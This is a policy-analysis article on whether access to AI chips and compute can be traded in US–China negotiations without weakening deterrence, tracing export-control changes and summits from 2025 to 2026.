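# AI and Compute Access in Great-Power Bargaining: Can They Be Traded Without Weakening Deterrence?

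## What compute, export controls and deterrence are

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States restricts the sale of the best of these chips to China through export controls, which are rules that forbid supplying an item, or access to it, to certain countries or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since 2025 the two governments have argued over these rules in the same talks as tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. An American president can therefore offer China chips in return for minerals or soybean purchases. Critics say that such a deal trades away security.

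The closest real case is the sale to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The legal news service JD Supra dates the announcement to 8 December 2025 and records the declared price as a 25 percent fee for the US government. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November and gave no reason.

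Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the sales infuriated "China hawks", who wanted to starve Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it won the licences, had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, argued that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The critics focused on China's capability and the defenders on American companies' customers, so each side could be right about the effect it was considering.

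### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

The security at stake is largely deterrence, which means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect failure or unacceptable consequences. A jeweller who keeps the watches in a steel cabinet practises deterrence by denial, because a thief stays away if he does not expect to get a watch. A jeweller who leaves them on an open counter but films every customer and prosecutes every theft practises deterrence by punishment. The thief could take a watch, but he expects the punishment to outweigh its value.

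The standard military example is Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Sea mines and anti-ship missiles that could sink an invasion fleet in the strait deter by denial. A threat to respond to a landing by striking Chinese bases or cutting Chinese banks off from the dollar deters by punishment. Both kinds of deterrence depend on what the rival expects, so a weapon it does not know about or a threat it does not believe will not deter it.

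An export control withholds a capability whatever the rival does next, so it is not in itself a deterrent. It becomes part of deterrence by punishment only when the supplier makes it conditional, for instance by selling chips now and threatening to stop if the buyer attacks a neighbour. The critics' main worry is that such a sale may also improve the buyer's forces and so make deterrence by denial harder.

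### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. An AI chip performs huge numbers of these operations at once. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires linking many thousands of chips together for weeks or months.

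Answering a query with a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less arithmetic than training the model, but a popular service answers a great many queries. The chip also has to read the model's weights from memory again for each fragment of text it produces, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, notes that inference may in some scenarios need fewer cutting-edge chips than training frontier models does. A restriction on chips can therefore limit training more than use.

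Few companies can supply such chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a policy paper that draws on Stanford University's AI Index, attributes 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to chips from three American companies, with 67 percent from Nvidia, 18 percent from Google and 11 percent from Amazon. China's Huawei had a small but growing share. These figures group capacity by chip company, regardless of where the chips are located.

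Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produces the H200 in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from a handful of suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in that equipment market. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the stacked, high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

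Supply is concentrated because a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, the know-how takes decades to build, and each company designs its products around the others' processes, so a newcomer has to catch up at several stages at once. This concentration lets a few allied governments shut off most of the world's supply, but American rules alone cannot do it reliably. The American Action Forum observes that US controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, and that foreign companies have filled the gap that American suppliers left.

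### How the rules measure a chip

US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it stops manufacturers from escaping the rule by quoting speeds at a different precision. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled class, as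 do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the H200. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data, but BIS counts only the speed without it. The H100, an older chip with the same advertised speed, is half as fast without sparsity, according to Nvidia's datasheet. Halving the H200's figure to 1,979 and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

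The table compares the H200 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia built for the Chinese market, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation. The H20 and B200 values are approximate and based on commonly reported specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
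| H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H200's TPP is between six and seven times the H20's, but its memory is only a fifth faster. The gap between the two chips is therefore much greater for training than for many kinds of inference, which TPP alone does not show. Such measures also become outdated. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), US agencies dropped an earlier measure because it could no longer be used to separate ordinary commercial machines from the specialised ones that mattered for security.

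### The controls and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Their stated aim, repeated in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, including AI models that could improve the design and use of weapons. The 2023 rule simplified the test for chips and extended the controls to more countries. In December 2024, the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last days, would have added worldwide licensing tiers and a control on the weights of certain advanced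 models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 chip, and in November it tightened the rules on remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network. Suppliers now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of combined total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that level. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

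Under these rules the seller applies for the licence, and BIS decides together with other reviewing agencies. In 2006 the group responsible for computer controls included the Departments of Defense, State and Energy alongside Commerce. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them an exceptional reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for China and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. The buyer's ownership matters as well as its location, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary need a licence too.

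The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes per second, limits that the H200 meets and the B200 exceeds. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that China will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured by total TPP, as customers in the United States have received. Military users may not receive the chips or access them remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

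Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported to China from the United States, and a shipment from anywhere else still faces a presumption of denial. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff.

A licence permits a sale without obliging anyone to buy. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

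Officials and analysts in Washington also disagree about what the controls are for. Shortly before Trump's second term, the Carnegie Endowment sorted their views into strategies of control (keep the best AI within a small group of allies), diffusion (sell it widely so that other countries build on American technology) and leverage (sell it in return for concessions). Trading chips for rare earths would be leverage. But Carnegie had in mind states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Washington hoped to win over, and a concession that is safe to make to a wavering partner may be unsafe to make to the country the controls were meant to hold back.

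### What a summit can settle

After two presidents exchange promises at a meeting, their agencies must write, amend or suspend rules to carry them out. Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect more than five weeks later, on 15 January 2026. In September 2025, BIS had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

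US law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) make such changes without prior notice or public comment. A president can therefore deliver a concession quickly, and he or a successor can withdraw it just as quickly. BIS does not always write the rules itself. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also takes part in the trade talks. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, announced in September 2026 that the two sides would extend their trade truce by two months.

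China also has to carry out its promises. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that, at the time of that extension, Bessent said Beijing was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. It also reports that US officials said deliveries of rare earths were falling short.

Congress could narrow what an American president can offer. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills the American Action Forum describes, would write limits on exports of the most advanced chips into statute, and BIS cannot suspend a statute as it suspended its own rule on affiliates.

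## How AI chips entered US–China talks, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington tightened China's access to AI technology at least four times and relaxed it four times. Trump and Xi met four times over roughly the same period. The public record links only some of the relaxations to Chinese concessions.

The table sorts the main events. An event counts as an exchange if both governments gave something up and at least one publicly linked the two concessions. It counts as a unilateral grant if Washington relaxed a control and neither government named a Chinese concession in return. The entries for topics kept off the agenda rely on what officials said afterwards, because the two governments negotiate in private.

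| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tightened, before any truce |
| May 2025 | Washington restricts chip-design software | Tightened during a truce |
| June–July 2025 | After talks in London, Washington lifts the software restriction and China releases rare earths | Exchanged |
| July–August 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales and claims 15 percent of the revenue | Disputed: exchanged, according to US officials; unilateral, according to China |
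| September 2025 | Washington extends its blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries | Tightened during a truce |
| October 2025 | At Busan, Washington suspends the subsidiaries rule and China suspends new rare-earth controls | Exchanged |
| October 2025 | Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Busan | Kept off the agenda |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington allows H200 sales and claims 25 percent | Granted unilaterally |
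| May 2026 | Chip controls at the Beijing summit | Kept off the agenda |
| September 2026 | In Washington, both sides extend the truce, including the suspension of the subsidiaries rule | Earlier exchange renewed |
| 16 November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access to chips abroad | Tightened during a truce |
| 19 November 2026 | Chip controls at the Shenzhen meeting | Absent from the announced results |

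### The London talks and the H20

In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). Days after China's move, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China even the weaker H20 chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government justified the requirement by citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and it named no concession that China could make to have the requirement lifted.

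Negotiators in Geneva agreed in May to cut tariffs for 90 days, but each side soon accused the other of breaking the deal. The US Commerce Department warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules. It also told makers of chip-design software to stop supplying China. American officials complained that China was still holding back rare earths.

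The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June. The American team included the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls and who had not taken part in Geneva. Neither government published the text of the agreement. Later that month China's Commerce Ministry said that China would approve eligible export applications for controlled goods and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictions. In early July the three main suppliers of design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, announced that Washington had lifted the ban on their sales.

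This was a limited exchange, in which each government gave up a restriction that was only weeks or months old. China regained access to software that its engineers had been able to buy until late May, and American manufacturers regained a supply of magnets that they had had until April.

The H20 is harder to classify. On the first day in London, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said he expected Washington to ease some controls in return for rare earths, but not those on Nvidia's high-end chips. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. Lutnick then told CNBC that the administration had included the chip in its deal over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 restriction had been a bargaining counter in both Geneva and London. China's Commerce Ministry said instead that the United States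 had approved the sales on its own initiative.

Both governments had reasons to give the accounts they did. Bessent and Lutnick faced critics at home who wanted to know what the country had received for the chips, while Beijing did not want to appear indebted for them. Chinese magnet exports recovered in June and July, but the timing does not show which account is right. A recovery would be expected if the H20 had been part of the deal, but exports would also have recovered under the London agreement alone, with the United States providing design software in return.

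In August Trump added a condition that applied only to the sellers, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, which would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly permitted chips. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had talked him down. Lawyers immediately objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the controls, bars the government from charging to consider a licence application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

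Little money was at stake because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million. The arrangement matters more because it gives the US Treasury an interest in approving sales while requiring nothing of the Chinese government. Even if Chinese customers bore part of the cost through higher prices, Washington would have gained money but no change in Chinese policy.

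### Busan and the subsidiaries rule

The next confrontation began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Until then, a Chinese company on the list could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary with a different name. Under the new rule, any company at least half owned by listed companies faced the same restrictions as its owners. On 9 October, China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Foreign manufacturers would have needed Chinese approval to export some products containing only traces of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

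When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, they agreed to de-escalate. According to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), China would pause its new controls, and Beijing said the United States had agreed in exchange to roll back the expanded restrictions on Chinese companies. The United States also halved the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, and China resumed buying soybeans.

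The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists the American suspension under "American actions" and the Chinese one under "Chinese actions", without linking the two. It also describes broader Chinese concessions than Beijing announced. According to the White House, China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, amounting to the "de facto removal" of every such control since 2023. China's Commerce Ministry announced a one-year pause of the October measures, Supply Chain Dive reported. The licensing system of April 2025 remained in force.

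In May 2026, because of this difference, Washington again sought and announced Chinese promises to address shortages of yttrium and scandium, two of the metals that China had placed under export licensing in April 2025. American negotiators were bargaining a second time for supplies that their government had described as already secured.

The subsidiaries rule was the only technology control that Washington agreed to suspend at Busan, and the suspension affected AI indirectly. It helped subsidiaries of listed companies buy less tightly controlled goods, such as parts, software and some manufacturing equipment. These goods matter a great deal to China's own chipmakers and server manufacturers, several of which are on the list. The suspension did not give Chinese companies access to the H200 or anything better, because they needed a licence for advanced AI chips in any case.

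Under other terms of the deal, China promised to end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust cases, and to let Nexperia, a Dutch-based and Chinese-owned manufacturer, resume shipping simple chips from its Chinese factories. Carmakers around the world depended on those chips. The deal therefore covered chips in both directions, but not the most advanced ones.

Before the meeting, Trump suggested that he might raise Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation of AI chips at the time. Afterwards, he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about chips but not about Blackwell, and that the Chinese would take the matter up with Nvidia. The fact sheet lists no AI chip sales.

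### The H200 approval

Less than six weeks later, Trump approved the H200. In his 8 December announcement, he wrote that he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. He stated the government's 25 percent share but did not mention anything China would do in return, and Beijing did not describe the approval as part of a bargain either.

Allowing H200 sales was a larger concession than any Washington had made in London or Busan. The concessions on design software, the H20 and the subsidiaries rule restored access that Chinese companies had lost within the previous few months, whereas they had never been able to legally buy the far more powerful H200. It is also the only one of these concessions for which the public record shows nothing given by China in return.

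A private understanding may have existed. Trump could have promised the chips at Busan and delayed the announcement, or he could have offered them to preserve the truce. China's later conduct is some evidence against an explicit trade, since a government that had made concessions to get the H200 would presumably have let its companies import it, and Beijing held back most of the shipments. By the administration's commercial reasoning, Washington did not need a concession from Beijing because it expected to benefit from the sale itself.

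The 25 percent share had a firmer legal basis than the earlier 15 percent. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips entering the United States, under a law that permits import duties on national-security grounds. H200s bound for China are subject to the tariff because they pass through the United States. Since it is legally an import tax, it avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, although its purpose is to collect a share of export sales.

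The US government's share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be $600 million, no longer a trivial sum, if customs officials value the chips at their sale price. As with the H20, the money comes from the transaction, and Beijing makes no commitment.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year of farm products, and renewed access for American beef. It also announces a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment. The two governments confined the Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

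The two governments again published different accounts of the summit. According to NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), China reported an agreement to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of products and said it expected Washington to hold tariffs at the level set in October 2025. The White House fact sheet omits both points. Neither government announced any change in the controls on AI chips.

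Chips remained an issue between the two countries even though they were kept off the agenda. In a 30 July video call with Bessent and Greer, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, expressed "serious concerns" about recent American restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese vice premier holds candid, in-depth, constructive exchange in video call* (2026). The brief statement did not identify the restrictions.

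Xi paid a return visit to Washington in September. On 23 September, after meeting He, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying the two sides had met to see whether they "could do a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", though he did not promise to finish one by January.

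Beijing confirmed the extension on 28 September. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the other results, including Chinese imports of American coal in 2027 and 2028, a working group on agriculture, and plans for communication about AI. The two governments also advanced the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods that China had mentioned in May. The White House released a list of American products on which China planned to lower duties, including farm goods and medical equipment. None of the announced results covered chip exports.

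The extension did involve technology, because the truce included the suspension of the subsidiaries rule. Both governments carried out the extension by renewing individual measures in early November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The bureau has not repealed the rule, so it will take effect again in January unless the bureau acts.

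Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, lists the steps that accompanied this one. China continued to suspend a 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees on American-linked ships, export controls on 16 American organisations and restrictions on 11 others. The Office of the US Trade Representative extended 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods and kept its own port fees suspended. The near-identical dates suggest that officials on both sides were following an agreed schedule.

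The extension left one large tariff question open. China's tariff commission noted that American courts had invalidated the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and that Washington planned to replace them under another law. It said it would adjust China's countermeasures accordingly. A dispute over the replacement tariffs could therefore end the truce, and the suspension of the subsidiaries rule with it, even if neither side made any new move on technology.

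### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

US–China relations both improved and worsened in November 2026. On 6 November, He spoke again by video with Bessent and Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that the Chinese side repeated its serious concern about recent restrictions, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes* (2026) adds that the Americans pressed Beijing on its earlier pledges. The renewed suspensions took effect on 9 November, and the Board of Trade first met on 13 November. On 16 November, two days before Trump was due to land in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to AI chips.

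Beijing objected the next day through two ministries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked Washington to return to consultation, which left Beijing free not to retaliate.

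The US Commerce Department described the measure as enforcement. In a statement quoted by Ganglani, it said the rule prevents companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. On this view, the measure did not affect the truce, because Washington had not withdrawn anything it had promised.

The American position is easier to defend on the published terms. The White House's list from Busan includes the specific measures Washington would suspend, but no general promise to refrain from new export controls. Beijing appeals to a "consensus" between the two presidents, which may include assurances that neither government has released. The two governments had the same dispute in May 2025, when Washington restricted design software soon after the Geneva truce. Listing suspended measures without addressing new ones makes this dispute likely whenever either side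 imposes a new measure.

It is unclear why the rule appeared so close to a summit. Washington may have wanted a new restriction in hand before the meeting, as something to offer or withhold, or the timing may have been largely accidental. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a long-expected measure that could help the department answer its critics. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration.

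Those divisions cannot simply have been between the trade negotiators and the security agencies, because Bessent, whose Treasury helped shape the rule, also leads the trade talks and sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. The Treasury's role was unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Bessent's involvement makes it more plausible that the administration had considered the effect on the talks, but it does not establish that the administration meant the rule as a bargaining counter.

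John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the measure on different grounds. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Taken literally, that would rule out trading Blackwell chips for any concession, but it would still allow trading the H200, which Washington was already licensing.

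Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The public mood was warm, and Xi had gone to the airport to meet Trump. He had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

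In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for each side to address the other's economic concerns. The account does not mention chip controls by name. According to the longer Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump said he wanted more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". Three days earlier, Washington had used the same phrase in the title of the remote-access rule to describe the technology it wanted to keep from Chinese companies. The English version omits Trump's remark, and neither version explains what such cooperation would involve.

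EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting ended without a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Xi's general request to address each other's concerns may well have covered the rule in private, but the rule stayed in force.

### Whether China retaliated, and what comes before 10 January

China's one-year suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November. Beijing could carry out its threat by letting the suspension lapse, which would restore the ban on these metals, used in semiconductors and military equipment.

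On 24 November, a week after the threat, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who called the decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". China kept its separate ban on exports to American military users. Reporting up to late November mentions no countermeasure against the remote-access rule.

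China showed less restraint in 2025, when it answered American measures with new controls on rare earths. This rule may have hurt less than the earlier ones, or Beijing may have valued the truce more than a quick response. China Money Network reports that Garcia Herrero thinks China wanted to protect its relationship with Trump and needed to negotiate "night and day" with friendly officials before the next summit. The extension lasts only two months, so Beijing has postponed its choice and can still impose the ban.

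Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Officials still have to write the action plan, and the agricultural working group has not yet met. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the main question was what it would take to extend the truce, and that the two sides might negotiate right up to the deadline. He also thought the dispute's main focus had shifted from tariffs to export controls.

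The suspensions of the subsidiaries rule, the port fees and much of the additional tariffs expire on 10 January. China's suspension of its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony lasts 17 days longer. If the truce collapsed, Beijing would therefore still have to decide whether to restore those restrictions after the American ones had returned, and could threaten to do so.

### How often AI access was exchanged

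Two of the four relaxations were exchanges by the test set out above: the one on design software after London and the one on the subsidiaries rule at Busan, which the two sides renewed in November 2026. The H20 relaxation was a third if one accepts Lutnick's and Bessent's account over the Chinese ministry's. No Chinese concession was announced in return for the H200. Nothing in the public record shows Washington trading Blackwell or any later chip for anything.

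In each of the two clear exchanges, Washington gave up a restriction it had imposed only weeks before. The ban on design software lasted about five weeks, and BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule six weeks after issuing it. China did much the same with its rare-earth controls of October 2025, most of which had not yet come into force. Each government was largely trading relief from a threat it had just created. Critics of chip deals chiefly fear giving up a lasting technological advantage, and the H200 approval comes closest to that. Still, a restriction that officials adopt for security reasons and then drop in exchange for minerals may have been worth keeping, even if it was new.

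These counts probably miss some bargains, because a government can also offer something by not acting. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had shelved planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security and did not intend to issue major new export controls, for fear of upsetting the truce. If that is right, China received a benefit that appears in no fact sheet. Outsiders can rarely identify such restraint, because they would have to know which rules officials had drafted and put aside.

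Official denials are weak evidence too. In June 2025 Hassett said the London bargain excluded Nvidia's high-end chips, and five weeks later two cabinet members described the H20 as part of it. Greer's statement that chip controls did not come up in Beijing may be accurate, but it does not rule out an understanding reached by other officials or on another day. Neither government has published a joint text of the London or Busan terms that would settle such questions.

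The remote-access rule will provide a clearer case. If Washington suspends it by January in return for minerals or purchases, the rule will have been traded like the design-software ban and the subsidiaries rule, whatever its drafters intended. If Washington keeps it while the truce continues, Beijing will have accepted tighter limits on AI access after publicly threatening to punish them.

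## The forms of AI access a state can trade, and which can be taken back

By November 2026, Washington had tightened or eased access to chip-design software, licensed chips, ordinary goods for subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and computing power rented abroad. A future deal could also include high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment or the use of a frontier model. An offer to trade AI access could mean any of these. For a supplier worried about deterrence, they are very different concessions, because it could cut off the benefits of only some of them if relations collapsed.

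The table compares forms of AI access by whether the giver can withdraw them, how fast they add to the other side's capability, how long the benefit lasts after a cut-off, and whether the giver can see how the other side uses them. It also includes two Chinese concessions from the same talks for comparison. The entries are rough judgements, since the working life of a chip or a machine varies.

| Concession | Can the giver withdraw it? | How soon it adds capability | How long the benefit lasts after a cut-off | Can the giver see the use? |
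|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean purchases (by China) | Yes, from the next cargo | Adds farm income, no military or AI capability | Until the farmers spend the money | Hardly matters |
| Rare earths (from China) | Future shipments only | Weeks | Until stocks run out, usually months | Partly, through export licences |
| One-off chip shipment | No | Weeks to months | Several years | Hardly |
| Standing chip licence | Future shipments only | Grows with each shipment | Several years for chips already delivered | Partly, through licence conditions |
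| Remote access to chips | Yes, if the operator cooperates | Days | None for the computing; trained models remain | Partly, through the operator |
| High-bandwidth memory | Future shipments only | Months | Several years | Hardly |
| Chipmaking equipment | No, though parts and servicing can stop | A year or more | A decade or more | Partly, during servicing |
| Suspension of a rule | Yes, but not the goods already bought | Depends on the goods | Depends on the goods | Hardly |
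| Frontier model used over a network | Yes, at once | Immediately | Little, apart from saved outputs | Largely, unless users hide their identity |
| Copy of a frontier model's weights | No | Immediately, given enough chips | Until better models replace it | No |

If China stops buying soybeans, American farmers lose next season's income but keep last season's, and the trade has made neither country's forces stronger. Rare earths matter more to security because they go into weapons, but factories use up their stocks and have to buy more, so a buyer's position gets worse every month after a supplier cuts it off. Chips are not used up by computing, so a buyer that loses access to new ones keeps the computing power it has and falls behind only as its rivals install better chips.

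### Chips, licences and suspended rules

A government that allows a single shipment of chips has very little control over them once they arrive. It could order the owner to switch them off, but a Chinese owner would have no reason to obey. Washington has not required this even of data centres that do have reason to obey American rules. In its guidance of 31 May 2026 on sales to Chinese-owned companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), this includes chips that may have arrived without a valid licence, until the bureau gives further notice.

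Sellers also learn little about what happens to the chips. Nvidia has developed a tool that reports where its chips are, but such checks are imprecise. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That could reveal that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not whether it was in a bank's data centre or a military laboratory across town. Nor would knowing a chip's location reveal what program it was running.

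A standing licence divides the concession into instalments. If a seller ships 20,000 chips a month and Washington revokes the licence after six months, the buyer keeps 120,000 chips and loses only later shipments. Smaller and more frequent shipments therefore leave the supplier less exposed to a broken promise, if it is willing to stop in time. The H200 licences have this form, but the buyer's government can also interrupt shipments. Beijing held back import approvals, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 while its licences remained available.

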